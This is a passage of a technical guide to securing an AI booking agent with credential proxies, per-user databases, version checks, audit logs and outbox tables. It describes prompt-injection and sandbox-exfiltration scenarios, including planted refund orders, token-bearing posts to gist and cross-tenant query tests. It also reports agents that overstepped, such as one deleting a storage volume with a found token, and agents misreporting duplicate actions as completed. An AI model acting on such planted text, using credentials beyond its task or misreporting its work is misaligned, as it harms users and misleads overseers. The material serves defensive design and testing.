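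Context argues that a compromised sandbox can do only what its task permits, and that planted text asking for the customer list would fail because the task's key doesn't authorise a bulk export. Whether the list is safe depends on what the task is permitted to do. Ana's agent can read bookings and send emails, so it could use those two permitted tools to send her guest list to an attacker.

A hostile script can even use the hidden credential to leak data to a permitted website. Docker's built-in GitHub setting adds the user's token to requests for several GitHub addresses, including `gist.github.com`, where people publish short pieces of text. If the network rules allow that address and the token permits posting, the script could publish files there under the user's account without seeing the token.

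Services sometimes return the secret, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy searches responses for secrets that users define themselves and masks them, even in several common encodings. It also rejects partial responses, because a script could use them to fetch a secret in pieces that the filter doesn't recognise. Docker acknowledges that the filter can't catch everything. The filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, and it can miss a secret that a service splits between two fields.

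Many services don't use web requests. A database connection usually sends its password in the database's own format, so a proxy that edits web headers can't insert it. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that only its web proxy adds credentials, although the network rules can permit other kinds of connection. Even for web requests, Docker adds keys only when the connection is encrypted. It forwards unencrypted requests with any credential the script supplied still in place.

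For SSH, a protocol for logging in to servers, Docker gives the sandbox access to a program on the host that signs with the user's private key. Code in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the key. A hostile script could still log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach. Ana's service can avoid most of these cases because the harness handles her database connection and the proxy works with a mail service that has an encrypted web interface.

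### Limiting what the credential can do

A credential should permit only what the task needs. PocketOS's token was for changing domains, so it didn't need permission to delete storage. Where a provider doesn't offer tokens that narrow, the proxy has to enforce the limit, which can be difficult. The command that deleted the volume, which Abdelwahab reproduces, is a request to one general address, and `volumeDelete` appears only in the body. A rule that checks only the address and the type of request can't distinguish a deletion from a domain change if both go to that address. The proxy would have to read the body and accept only operations on an approved list.

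ZenML's demonstration is less strict and adds its header to every request for a permitted host. ZenML recommends lists of permitted addresses and request types for real use. The proxy in Maiti's system limits the destination, number and size of requests. A size limit can stop a script from uploading a whole database, but it wouldn't affect Ana's refund, because a request to refund €180 is no larger than a request to refund €5.

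A stolen or forgotten credential is less dangerous if it expires soon. The task key in Context's design expires with the session. Railway now offers a server for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk, and the user chooses which projects a tool may access. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the PocketOS agent found it. But Ana's agent made its mistake within minutes of her request, when even a very short-lived credential would still have worked. Caching can also delay a change of keys. Docker keeps a fetched service key for 55 minutes by default, so its proxy may keep sending an old key for that long.

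Each user should have separate credentials. If the proxy uses Ana's own payment credential, the provider can reject an attempt to refund another landlord's guest, even if planted text supplies a valid payment number. If the whole service used one key, the provider would accept that request, and only the operator's own checks could stop it. Context recommends using the individual user's access for this reason, as do Kenney and colleagues. The operator then has more credentials to store and renew, and someone who breaks into the store gets all of them.

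### Which checks would have limited the €180 refund

Kenney and colleagues recommend using ordinary code outside the model to check a request's destination, type, format, customer and volume, and having a person approve money transfers. The table shows how such checks apply to Ana's refund and to a guest's planted instruction to refund every stay this month. The €100 and €200 limits are made up.

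| Check at the proxy | €180 refund for booking 7 | Planted order to refund every stay |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted address and request type | Allows it | Allows all of them |
| Payment belongs to Ana | Allows it | Allows all of hers, but no other landlord's |
| No single refund above €100 | Blocks it | Blocks only the larger ones |
| No more than €200 a day | Allows it | Blocks any that would take the total above €200 |
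| Ana confirms each refund | Holds it until she answers | Holds each one until she answers |

The first two checks don't catch Ana's mistake because the request is valid and concerns her own guest. The €100 limit blocks it, but would also block a correct refund of the same size. If most of her stays cost more than €100, she would soon ask the operator to raise the limit. The daily limit works better against the planted order, which it would stop after one refund of that size.

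Confirmation is the only check in the table that could distinguish a wrong €180 refund from a right one, but Ana needs to see the guest's name and the dates. She is unlikely to spot a mistake from "Refund €180?" alone.

Code could catch this error without Ana. The agent treated booking 7 as a duplicate although the guest had booked two different weeks. Before refunding a supposed duplicate, the refund tool could check that another confirmed booking has the same guest, flat and dates. The tool should do this check because the proxy receives the payment request but has no access to Ana's bookings. The proxy should enforce the spending limits so that they still apply if a bug in the tool lets a bad request through.

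If a provider treats a missing amount as a full refund, a proxy that limits refund amounts must reject requests that leave the amount out. A daily total has to survive restarts, and every copy of the proxy must share it. Otherwise two copies could each allow €200.

### Testing with a dummy secret

For the first test, an operator creates a long random string, stores it as Ana's payment key in a test copy of the service and sets up a fake payment provider that accepts it. A script in the sandbox then searches for the string in the environment variables, every readable file and the process list, which shows the command that started each running program. The search should include hidden files, Git's configuration and common encodings of the string. Docker warns that a secret typed in a command can appear in the process list and the shell's history.

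The search should find nothing. The operator then requests a refund and checks that the fake provider received the dummy key. If it didn't, the search may have found nothing only because nobody had set up the key. ZenML's demonstration includes a similar comparison, in which a search of the agent container's environment finds no token but the proxy's environment contains it.

The operator should also search the session log and the proxy's log for the key after the refund. The fake provider can then return an error that repeats the request's headers, first as plain text and then with the key split between two fields. If the split key reaches the sandbox, masking is not enough, and the tool should return only the fields the agent needs, such as the refund's status and amount.

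For the second test, the operator adds another landlord with a different dummy key. From Ana's session, a script asks the proxy to use that landlord's credential, then tries to refund one of that landlord's guests by changing each identifier in the request. The proxy should refuse and log every attempt without sending the second key to the fake provider. A refund from the second landlord's own session should succeed. If the attempts from Ana's session succeed too, the proxy is probably choosing the credential based on an identifier in the request instead of the session.

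The operator should then end Ana's session and repeat one of her earlier valid requests with the same session token. The proxy should reject the request. In a new session, the fake provider can respond to a refund request with a redirect to a second test server at a different address. The proxy must not send the dummy key to that server, even if it follows the redirect.

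## Giving each user a separate database

A credential proxy limits what Ana's agent can do at the payment provider. What the agent can do to stored data depends on how the service separates landlords' records. Suppose Ana is one of 10,000 landlords who use the service.

The simplest layout puts everyone's bookings in one table, adds a column for the owner, and relies on application code to filter every query by that column. A developer at the software company 37signals described how someone can forget the filter, write a query that works in tests, and expose customers' data to each other in production. Row-level security moves the filter into the database, which applies it to every query on the table. A third layout gives each user a separate database, and a fourth gives one to each agent or task.

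| Layout | What a forgotten filter exposes | What a hostile query exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tables, filtered by application code | Every landlord's bookings | Every landlord's bookings |
| Shared tables with row-level security | Only Ana's, if the connection carries her identity | Only Ana's, unless the query can change that identity or runs under an administrator's role |
| A database per user | Only Ana's | Only Ana's, unless the query can open other databases |
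| A database per agent or task | Only what that agent has stored or received | The same, unless the query can open other databases |

Separate databases may not isolate users if the model writes its own queries. SQLite, a small database engine that keeps a whole database in one file, has an `ATTACH` command that lets a connection to one database open another. A service that allows such queries must disable that command or prevent the process running them from opening other users' files.

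The layouts also differ in running costs, especially for migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, such as a new column.

| Layout | Migrations | Reports across users | Backups | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tables, filtered by application code | One for everybody | One query | One, but restoring Ana's data means picking out her rows | One shared pool |
| Shared tables with row-level security | One for everybody | One query, under a role that bypasses the filter | The same | One shared pool, but each transaction must first set the user's identity |
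| A database per user | One per user, and some may fail | A query to every database, or a separate copy for analysis | One per user, so the operator can restore Ana's alone | One per active user |
| A database per agent or task | One per agent, though short-lived databases may never need one | The same, sometimes even for a report on Ana alone | One per agent, or none for scratch work | One per running agent |

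Some services compromise by giving each customer a separate set of tables on one database server. Arkency's *People's experiences with approaches to multitenancy* quotes an original author of Apartment, a library for this layout. He never had to worry about one customer seeing another's data, but migrations became slow and error-prone.

### Two vendors' arguments

Cockroach Labs, which sells the distributed database CockroachDB, argues for row-level security in *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) because filtering in application code works only if every code path does it correctly. If the filter is missing, an agent may read another customer's data and act on it, so the leak can spread through later tool calls. Row-level security can also reject writes that carry another customer's identifier.

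The company's sample code illustrates the argument, apparently by accident. In the function that fetches an agent's memories, a comment describes a filter by customer as an extra precaution, but the query doesn't include one. The omission does no harm when row-level security is on.

The sample is weaker against hostile queries. The application sets a variable called `app.tenant_id` at the start of each transaction, and the database checks each row against it. A model that can run arbitrary SQL can set that variable to another landlord's identifier. Members of the admin role bypass the filter, so Cockroach Labs tells customers to connect agents under a less privileged role. The company also acknowledges that database isolation alone would not have prevented the three security incidents it cites.

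Turso, which sells a SQLite-compatible database and hosting for it, argues in *Building AI Agent Databases* for giving each agent its own database. If an agent writes bad data, it corrupts only its own database, and an engineer investigating it has only that small database to open. Deleting everything an agent stored takes one operation. Under Turso's pricing, an idle database costs only its storage, so thousands of mostly idle ones can be affordable. Turso concedes that reports across agents take extra work, and it considers the layout a poor fit for transactions that span several agents.

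Each vendor recommends what it sells, and neither measures how often its layout leaks data. Row-level security is a good choice when customers share records or the operator constantly needs reports across all customers. Ana and the other landlords share no records, so separate databases suit them better. The social network Bluesky used this design at large scale, giving every user a separate SQLite database, according to an account quoted by Willison (2024). This reportedly removed the need to worry about replicas, though Bluesky still backed up all the data.

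A database per agent would be worse for Ana's bookings than a database per user. If one agent managed bookings and another prepared her accounts, each would need a copy of the bookings, and the copies could become inconsistent. The bookings should stay in Ana's database, but a task can have its own database for working files.

### Choosing the database from the login

Separate databases help only if each request reaches the right one. When Ana logs in, the server creates a session tied to her permanent user number. The harness uses that number to find and open her database before the model runs, and every tool in the run uses that database. No tool takes an argument that specifies the user, as Ubl and Arora advise.

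The harness should fill in the `tenant_id` argument from the session and leave it out of the function description the model receives. Published sample code often does this differently. For example, Cockroach Labs' sample functions take `tenant_id` as an argument. If an engineer gave them to the model unchanged, row-level security would give it access to the rows of whichever customer it named.

In *One Database Per User with Cloudflare Durable Objects and Drizzle ORM*, Tane builds a notes service on Durable Objects, small programs hosted by Cloudflare that each have private storage. The code takes the user's name from the web address and never checks a login, so anyone who requests `/bob` gets Bob's notes, even though Tane promises that users can't reach each other's data. An example in Cloudflare's *Store and sync state* also reads a user identifier from the web address. These examples are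 simplified, but if someone copies them without adding a login check, anyone can open any user's database.

If the identifier is missing, Ana's service should return an error and stop the run. Some examples in Cloudflare's *Rules of Durable Objects* instead fall back to an object called "default" or "lobby". That is reasonable for a chat room, but in Ana's service it would put every landlord without an identifier into one shared database. In Cockroach Labs' sample, a missing identifier matches no rows, which prevents a leak but might lead the agent to conclude that Ana has no bookings.

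Usernames make poor routing keys. In Tane's code, the same name always leads to the same database, so if Bob closed his account and the service kept his data, the next person to register as Bob would get access to it. Routing by a random number that the service never reuses avoids this. When Ana schedules a run, the harness should save her number with the schedule, because nobody will be logged in to supply it when the run starts.

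When users share tables, each user's identity also has to reach the database. Oracle A-Team points out that if every request uses one privileged account, the database can't identify who sent a query. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes passing details from the user's login token into the database session, where row filters and audit records can use them.

### A migration across 10,000 databases

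Suppose the operator wants to add a `version` column to every landlord's bookings table, and the migration would fail in 1% of databases. The operator first releases code that works with or without the column, then tries the migration on a random sample. A sample of 100 databases has a 63% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

The migration then runs on the rest. In each database, one transaction adds the column and records the new schema version. At the end, 9,900 databases have the column and 100 don't. Say 80 of those failed because they were busy, and a retry fixes them. The other 20 may have failed because an old repair left their tables in an unexpected form, and someone has to examine them.

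Those 20 landlords can keep using the booking screen through the old code. The operator should block the agent's writes to their databases, because without the column there is no check for outdated data. The old code has to stay until no database needs it. If the operator had released code that required the column before running the migration, all 10,000 landlords could have seen errors, and 100 would still have seen them after the migration.

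A shared table would need only one migration, so no user's database could be left on the old schema. But a faulty migration would affect all 10,000 landlords at once, whereas migrating a sample of separate databases first can reveal the fault when it has affected only a few hundred.

Tane and Cloudflare run migrations when an object starts, before it handles any requests. This spreads the work out, but if a user logs in only once a year, their database can stay on an old version for a year. If the migration fails, the user finds out when they can't use the service. The operator can find such failures early by waking every object in the background after a release.

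### Rereading before writing

Ana's database is the source of truth only if the service treats everything else as a copy, including prompts, the harness's summaries and the agent's memory files. At Luzzardi's company, several engineers used one agent at the same time. If each session had kept its own memory files and synchronised them at the end, parallel sessions would have worked from outdated notes, so the company moved the files to a shared database where every session could read the latest version.

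Two sessions can overwrite each other's changes even if both read the latest version first. Luzzardi says the later write currently replaces the earlier one, and he expects this to cause problems. If two sessions read the same note and each adds a line, the second write erases the first session's line.

A version column prevents this. Booking 15 is at version 1 when the agent first reads it. The mistaken cancellation at 10:02 makes it version 2, and Ana's phone correction at 10:20 makes it version 3. Suppose the agent had still been working at 10:25 and tried to add a note by rewriting the whole row from a copy it had read at 10:05. Without a check, that write would bring back the wrong phone number. With one, the update includes the version the agent read:

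```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET phone = :old_phone, notes = :note, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 15 AND version = 2;
```

No row matches, so nothing changes. The harness sends the model the conflict and the current row, and the model decides again what to write. If a change covers several bookings, one mismatch should cancel the whole transaction.

The harness has to store the version number of the copy the model read. If it fetched the latest version number just before writing and used that instead, the check would nearly always pass, even though the model had based its decision on the older copy. Every other writer, including the booking screen, has to increase the version number too.

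The check does not detect new rows. At 10:20 Ana gives booking 22's dates to booking 41. If the agent then tried to put another guest in the flat on those dates, every row it had read could still be unchanged. The tool that adds bookings must look for overlapping dates in the same transaction that inserts the booking. Version numbers also would not have prevented the agent's original mistake, because all twelve rows were up to date when it cancelled them.

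### One object per user at Cloudflare

A Durable Object runs in one place on one thread, and only that object can access its storage. Cloudflare recommends using one object for each unit that needs coordination, such as a user, and warns against sending all requests through a single object. In Ana's service, her agent and her booking screen would both send requests to her object.

Requests can conflict even on a single thread. In Cloudflare's example, two requests each take the next number from a counter. The first reads the counter and pauses for storage, and the second reads the same value during the pause, so both return the same number. Cloudflare fixed this with input gates, which block all new events except storage results from reaching the object while a storage operation is in progress. Output gates hold back outgoing messages until earlier writes are stored. If Ana's object called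 the mail service directly, it couldn't send a cancellation email before it had stored the cancellation.

Input gates don't cover requests to outside services, which usually include calls to a language model. While the object waits for the model's reply, Ana can change booking 15, and the agent's next write may rely on old data. Cloudflare recommends reading a version number before the outside call and checking that it hasn't changed before writing. The object could instead block all other requests during the call, but Ana's booking screen would freeze for ten seconds if the model took that long to reply.

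Serial execution also limits speed. Cloudflare estimates that an object handles 200 to 500 requests a second when each involves complex work such as storage writes. Lumenize's *What I got wrong about Durable Object throughput* reports measuring about 400 transactions a second. One landlord won't come near those rates or the 10 GB storage limit that Tane gives for an object. Reports that cover several landlords are harder to produce, and Tane uses a separate database for analytics. If Ana's operator does the same, that database should leave out guests' names and phone numbers, because it combines all the landlords' data.

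### Osaurus and AgentFS

Osaurus applies several of these ideas to agents on a Mac. Its database feature is off by default. When the user turns it on, the agent designs its own tables and uses them through tools whose names begin with `db_`.

| Task | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Structure | Inspect, create, alter and migrate tables |
| Writing | Insert, update, delete and restore rows, or import them from a file |
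| Reading | Run read-only queries, with a cap on the results and a flag when the cap cuts them off |
| Other SQL | Use a restricted tool that blocks commands such as `DROP TABLE` |

In Osaurus, deleting a row only marks it as deleted, so the agent or the user can bring it back. The model has no tool for erasing a row permanently. Osaurus records every change in a hidden changelog, including who made it and during which run, and the user can see this history in a History screen. The model receives table names and column types with each request, but no rows unless the agent reads them.

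Each database has a 100 MB quota by default, with a warning at about 80%. Beyond the limit, Osaurus rejects writes and tells the model to delete or move older rows. But deleting rows shouldn't free any space, because the delete tool keeps them in the file. A service that copies this design needs to let the user or operator permanently erase old rows.

Osaurus gives each agent its own database and lets the agent change its table structures, so it suits a personal notebook better than a booking service. Such changes would break a booking screen that expects certain columns. Ana's operator could reuse the tools for reading and writing rows but should keep control of the table structures.

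Working files, such as the spreadsheets for Ana's annual accounts, have to outlast the sandbox but don't belong in the bookings table, so they need a different store. AgentFS, a project from Turso, keeps such files in a SQLite database. Enberg and Costa's *The Missing Abstraction for AI Agents* describes one database file that contains a filesystem, a store for small pieces of state, and a log of tool calls. An operator can take a snapshot by copying that file.

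AgentFS can also protect files that already exist. As Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* explains, the first time an agent changes such a file, AgentFS copies the whole file into the database and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, AgentFS records that it should appear missing. The original stays intact in both cases. In Turso's example, the agent can still read the rest of the computer, including any credentials stored there, and can write to a few folders on the host.

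The other two parts of AgentFS have gaps. In nbbaier's copy of the *Agent Filesystem Specification*, programs record a tool call once it completes, so a crash during the call leaves no entry. The store for small pieces of state overwrites old values without a version check. Turso labels the software beta and advises users to keep backups. For now, it suits the accounts agent's spreadsheets better than Ana's bookings.

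### Typed tools or free SQL

A typed tool is a function with fixed arguments, such as `cancel_bookings`, which takes a list of booking numbers. With free SQL, the model writes the database command itself. Rivet documents a single tool that runs any SQL query on an agent's own database.

If the agent can write its own SQL, Ana can ask which guests stayed more than twice last year even if no developer anticipated the question. This also keeps the list of tools short. Luzzardi argues that each extra tool takes some of the model's attention away from the others and that having two similar tools makes mistakes more likely. He offers no measurements, and his example is about tools for reading files, but the point applies to a service with forty nearly identical database tools.

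Free-form SQL makes it harder to see what a write will change. A model asked to cancel duplicates might write one command that cancels every booking by any guest with more than one, including the originals. With `cancel_bookings`, the model has to list the twelve bookings, and the tool can check each booking's version and run the duplicate check suggested for refunds, which would have prevented the cancellation of bookings 7, 15 and 22.

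Not all typed tools give this protection. PerSQL's *Typed tools from live schema* describes software that generates tools for selecting, inserting, updating and deleting rows in each table. These tools are more limited than arbitrary SQL, but a general tool for updating bookings won't check for a remaining duplicate unless someone adds that check.

Datasette, Simon Willison's database software, takes an intermediate approach. In an example from Willison, the agent proposes a write in SQL, and the software lists the operation, the table and the permissions required before asking the user to approve it. Ana, unlike a developer, probably can't judge such a request.

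Ana's service should therefore let the agent read with any SQL query but write only through a small number of typed tools. The database connection for these queries should be read-only, because a filter that looks for dangerous words in a query can miss some. Each query also needs a time limit and a row limit. Planted text could still make the agent read Ana's whole guest list, so the agent should not have access to tables it doesn't need.

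### Testing access across users and stale writes

A test database with only one landlord can't reveal a missing filter, because every row belongs to the right person. The operator should create a second landlord, with a guest whose name is a long random string, and check that the string appears in the second landlord's own session. From Ana's session, a script then tries to find it by:

- adding the second landlord's number to every tool call and web address
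- running queries without filters, if the service allows free SQL
- opening the second landlord's database file with `ATTACH`
- changing the identity variable, if the service uses shared tables

Every attempt should fail or return only Ana's data. A request with no user number should produce an error rather than an empty list or a default database. The script should also send several hundred requests from both sessions at once, since a reused connection may still carry the previous user's identity. With shared tables, the test must use the same database role as the live service, because an administrator's role would bypass the filter and the test would not check what the agent's role can access.

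To test how stale writes are handled, the operator pauses the agent after it reads booking 15, corrects the phone number on the booking screen, and lets the agent continue. The agent's update should change no rows, and the corrected phone number should remain. After the agent rereads the booking, a second attempt should succeed. If the first attempt succeeds, the harness may be fetching a fresh version number just before it writes, or the booking screen may not be incrementing the version number.

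The operator can then pause the agent before it cancels twelve bookings, edit one of them, and let the agent resume. None of the twelve should change status. In the last test, the agent checks that a flat is free, the operator adds booking 41 for the same dates, and the agent tries to book the flat for someone else. The database should reject the agent's booking even though no row the agent read has changed.

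## Recording every change in the same transaction as the change

A version check can stop an agent from overwriting Ana's phone correction, but it keeps no history. When the agent cancels twelve bookings, the session log records only that `cancel_bookings` succeeded. If the agent could write any SQL, the result might be only "run_sql succeeded". Even the text of the command may not show which rows changed. A command that cancels every booking by guest 31 changes whichever rows match at 10:02, and by 11:00 nobody can repeat that search on the table as it was then. The command succeeds whether it matches two rows or none.

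Even a tool call that lists the booking numbers leaves out the old values. If one of the twelve bookings had been provisional instead of confirmed, someone working from the tool call alone would restore it to the wrong status. *Always-On Agents* points out that if a system doesn't save this history when it writes, an auditor can later inspect only the current value.

Monitoring tools keep traces of model and tool calls, but these can have gaps. In a reply to Tanishq1030's post on LangChain's developer forum, *What is the equivalent of a transaction log for agent systems?*, pawel-twardziak warns that tracing software may record only a sample of calls or drop some under load.

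The agent's own report is worse evidence of what it did. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran agents against simulated services that lost, delayed or repeated requests. In 90% of the runs where an agent caused a duplicate action, it reported the task as completed.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes judging a log by whether a program can answer common audit questions from it. A full record of prompts and tool calls can fail this test. For Ana's complaint, the questions are which rows the run changed, what each contained before, what allowed the change, and whether anyone has changed them since.

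### The log table

The table below defines an audit log with the information needed to answer those questions and gives the entries for two of the twelve cancellations. The log stores the whole row before and after each change, but the table shows only the columns that changed.

| Field | What it records | Booking 7 | Booking 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `seq` | Position in the log, assigned by the database | 303 | 306 |
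| `changed_at` | Time of the change | 10:02:41 | 10:02:41 |
| `user_id` | Person whose login started the change | 4821 (Ana) | 4821 (Ana) |
| `run_id` | Agent run, empty for a change made by hand | run-88 | run-88 |
| `tool_call_id` | Matching tool call in the session log | call-3 | call-3 |
| `table_name` | Table that changed | bookings | bookings |
| `row_key` | Row that changed | 7 | 15 |
| `old_values` | Row before the change, empty for an insertion | confirmed, version 1 | confirmed, version 1 |
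| `new_values` | Row after the change, empty for a deletion | cancelled, version 2 | cancelled, version 2 |
| `approval_id` | Decision that allowed the change | rule-12 | rule-12 |
| `model_version`, `harness_version` | Software that made the change | model-A, 5.2 | model-A, 5.2 |

The twelve cancellations are entries 301 to 312. They all have the same timestamp, so a reader needs the sequence number to put them in order. Ana's edits at 10:20 are entries 313 and 314, which have no run, tool call or model recorded. Anyone repairing booking 15 can see from entry 313 that she changed the phone number after the agent cancelled the booking.

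The tool-call identifier lets an investigator find the prompt and the comparison script in the session log. The approval identifier points to a stored decision, which may be a person's answer or, as here, a permission rule. If Ana had approved the cancellations, an investigator could check that record to see whether her approval covered bookings 7 and 15. The version fields help the operator trace faults that affect many users. If a new harness release mishandles dates, the operator can search for every change it made.

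Published designs cover different parts of this. The audit table in Cockroach Labs' *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026) stores the old and new values and the credentials used, but has no field for the tool call, the approval or the model. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to the session, the model, the agent's plan and the version of the policy that allowed it. The entry describes a call rather than a database row, so one call that cancelled twelve bookings would produce only one entry.

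### What a crash leaves behind

Suppose the harness crashes while cancelling the bookings. The damage to the record depends on the order in which it writes.

| Order of work | Crash happens | Bookings | Audit log | What a reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change, then log | Between the two | Cancelled | No entries | The agent cancelled nothing |
| Log, then change | Between the two | Confirmed | Twelve cancellations | The agent cancelled twelve bookings |
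| Both in one transaction | Before the commit | Confirmed | No entries | Nothing |
| Both in one transaction | After the commit | Cancelled | Twelve cancellations | Nothing |

If the harness changes the bookings first and stops before writing to the log, an investigator following up the guest's 11:00 complaint will find no trace of the agent in the log. The earliest entry for booking 15 is Ana's phone correction, and its old values already show the booking as cancelled. The investigator might reasonably suspect that someone cancelled it by hand. A replacement harness that checks the log before repeating work would also find no cancellations and make the call again. The version check would reject the second call, but the guests might never get their emails.

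If the harness writes the log first, the replacement finds twelve entries and skips the cancellation. It then emails twelve guests about bookings that are still confirmed. The same false record can appear without a crash if the version check rejects the change after the harness has logged it.

Some systems log before they act. Context's *Two records of every action* (2026) describes a log that records each permission decision before the action, and a separate store for the model's prompts and replies. Logging first is right for permissions, because the agent had permission even if the action never happened. But neither a permission nor a model's reply proves that a row changed, although Context says the two records together also show the final effect.

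Logging first also suits work that the database can't include in a transaction. *L3M* stores its decision to start a model call or tool before starting it, so that after a crash the next pass can see what is outstanding. Changes to Ana's bookings don't need this, because her database can store the change and its log entry together:

```sql
BEGIN IMMEDIATE;
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled', version = version + 1
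WHERE id = 7 AND version = 1;
INSERT INTO audit_log ( ... ) VALUES ( ... );
-- the same two statements for the other eleven bookings
COMMIT;
```

If an update matches no row, the harness rolls everything back. If the connection fails during the commit, the harness can search the log for call-3 to find out whether the commit succeeded.

Cockroach Labs recommends a transaction wherever an interrupted tool call could leave data that looks valid but is wrong. Its sample code uses a transaction for a task and its result but inserts the audit record outside any transaction, so a crash can leave the log incomplete. The sample also has the old and new values typed into the command instead of read from the row, so a coding error can make the log false.

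The transaction reliably keeps the log consistent with the data only if both are in the same database. If the log is in a second SQLite file and SQLite is in write-ahead mode, a power failure can leave one file changed and the other unchanged, because the transaction is atomic only within each file.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, writes its internal state, permissions, planned external actions and audit records in one transaction. The transaction excludes file changes, model calls and calls to other services, because the database can't reverse them if the transaction fails. The harness should finish its model calls before opening the transaction, so that they don't delay the booking screen.

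When a change and its log entry share a transaction, the change fails if the entry can't be written. If the disk is too full for a log entry, Ana can't correct a phone number. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured a related problem by making an agent runtime's evidence files fail. The runtime did not finish any action without its evidence, and 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Ana's service should still use a shared transaction, provided the operator gets an alert when this happens.

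Logging also takes time. On Xu's Linux machine, a version that kept permissions and logs only in memory handled 319 actions a second. Saving them to disk cut that to 163, and the full set of safeguards cut it to 42. The full version added a median of four database transactions per action. Adding log entries to a transaction that would happen anyway should add less time, and one landlord needs far fewer than 42 changes a second.

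### Triggers and tool code

Either the tool code or the database can write the audit log entries. Code in the `cancel_bookings` tool has access to the run, the tool call and the approval, but it records only its own changes. If a developer forgets to add logging to another tool, or a support engineer edits a booking by hand, the log will miss those changes.

A trigger is a piece of code that the database runs whenever a row changes, inside the same transaction. It covers every tool, the booking screen and the support engineer, and it reads the old values from the row itself. But it doesn't know why the change happened. The harness can supply that through a one-row table, here called `change_context`, which it fills at the start of each transaction and empties before the commit:

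```sql
CREATE TRIGGER log_booking_update AFTER UPDATE ON bookings
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO audit_log (changed_at, user_id, run_id, tool_call_id,
                         table_name, row_key, old_values, new_values)
  VALUES (strftime('%Y-%m-%dT%H:%M:%fZ', 'now'),
          (SELECT user_id FROM change_context),
          (SELECT run_id FROM change_context),
          (SELECT tool_call_id FROM change_context),
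          'bookings', NEW.id,
          json_object('status', OLD.status, 'phone', OLD.phone,
                      'version', OLD.version),
          json_object('status', NEW.status, 'phone', NEW.phone,
                      'version', NEW.version));
END;
```

A real trigger would list every column and fill in the approval and version fields the same way. Insertions and deletions need their own triggers.

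If a program doesn't fill `change_context`, each `SELECT` in the trigger returns an empty value. The log table doesn't allow an empty `user_id`, so the database rejects the change. If the trigger instead copied its entry from `change_context` with `INSERT ... SELECT`, an empty table would produce no entry and the change would go through unlogged.

Triggers miss some changes:

- **Schema changes.** SQLite's triggers respond to changes in rows. If someone drops the bookings table, its triggers disappear with it and no deletion reaches the log. PostgreSQL can run triggers on schema changes, but the operator has to set them up separately.
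- **Replaced rows.** When SQLite's `REPLACE` command deletes a row to make room for a new one, the deletion trigger runs only if the operator has turned on a setting called `recursive_triggers`.
- **Direct file access.** Anyone who copies last week's file over Ana's database replaces the data and the log together. The two still agree, so only a copy of the log kept elsewhere would reveal the swap.

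When the operator adds a `version` column to bookings, the migration should write its own log entry and recreate the triggers in the same transaction. Otherwise, the old triggers would keep running but leave the new column out of every entry.

Ana's service should use triggers to record the values and have the harness supply the reason. Tool code alone is enough if every write goes through a few functions and nobody edits the data by hand. Osaurus comes close to that because it has a fixed set of database tools.

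### Event sourcing in Springdrift

Event sourcing avoids a second write by computing the current bookings from the log. The drawback, according to arc42's *transactional outbox*, is that it requires a new way of storing data.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that runs continuously and stores its facts, tasks, messages and other records in ten append-only files. The program works out its current state by replaying those files. Over 23 days with one user, the system wrote 24,035 entries to its log of model calls, tool calls and safety decisions. Brady uses that log to reconstruct a 56-second piece of work with six model calls and five tool calls, without access to the running system.

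Springdrift still lost records or left them incomplete. The agent once found that a day's detailed records were missing, although its 20 summary entries for that day had survived. It suggested that the system had kept the detailed records only in memory and lost them in a restart. Two weeks later it found records marked "pending", with no token counts, for work whose tools had returned results. Brady traces the second problem to code that delivered replies without completing their records.

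The summaries can also go missing, because a separate process writes them after each reply and the system doesn't wait for it to finish. A crash before then would leave a reply with no summary, just as a crash can leave a booking change with no log entry when Ana's harness makes the change first. Brady's episodes show that event sourcing doesn't prevent missing records when a system acts before it writes the event, but they can't show how often records go missing, because they come from one installation and were chosen as illustrations.

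Replay also adds work at start-up. By default, Springdrift loads at most the last 30 days of its main records into memory when it starts and leaves older ones on disk. That may be enough for an agent's notes, but if Ana's service did the same, a booking made in January for July would be missing from the current bookings after a restart in March. An event-sourced booking service has to either replay every record or regularly save the computed state and start from there.

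Many systems mix the two approaches. OpenHands, by Wang and colleagues, keeps an append-only log of the agent's actions beside ordinary fields, such as the agent's status, that the program overwrites. Recovery after a crash took under 20 milliseconds. Ana's bookings should stay in a table for the reasons given earlier, but her service can replay the log on an old copy of her database as a check. The result should match her current bookings.

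### The outbox table

The transaction doesn't cover the emails, which the agent sent in separate tool calls after the commit. If the harness had crashed in between and never resumed, twelve guests would have lost their bookings without hearing about it. Sending the emails before the commit would be worse, because if the commit failed, guests would have emails about cancellations that never happened.

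An outbox is a table of external effects that the service intends to perform. With one, `cancel_bookings` adds twelve emails to the table in the same transaction as the cancellations:

```sql
INSERT INTO outbox (effect_id, tool_call_id, kind, payload, status)
VALUES ('run-88/call-3/7', 'call-3', 'email',
        '{"booking": 7, "template": "cancelled"}', 'pending');
```

A separate program, the relay, looks for pending rows in the outbox, sends each email through the credential proxy and marks the row as sent. If the transaction fails, its outbox rows are rolled back and no email goes out. If the harness crashes just after the commit, the rows stay in the outbox until the relay processes them. The refund tool likewise records the €180 refund in Ana's database and adds a payment to the outbox in one transaction.

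*Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, adds fields that record the authority behind each effect. Its outbox marks each effect as pending, released, aborted or manually recovered, so an auditor can tell a blocked email from one that was sent. How long an effect should wait before release is a separate decision.

The relay can find new rows by querying the table repeatedly, which puts some load on the database. It can instead read the database's internal transaction log, a method Richardson describes in *Pattern* as accurate but specific to each database. Checking all 10,000 SQLite files every second would be wasteful. Ana's harness can notify the relay after each commit, and a less frequent check can find any rows whose notifications were lost in a crash.

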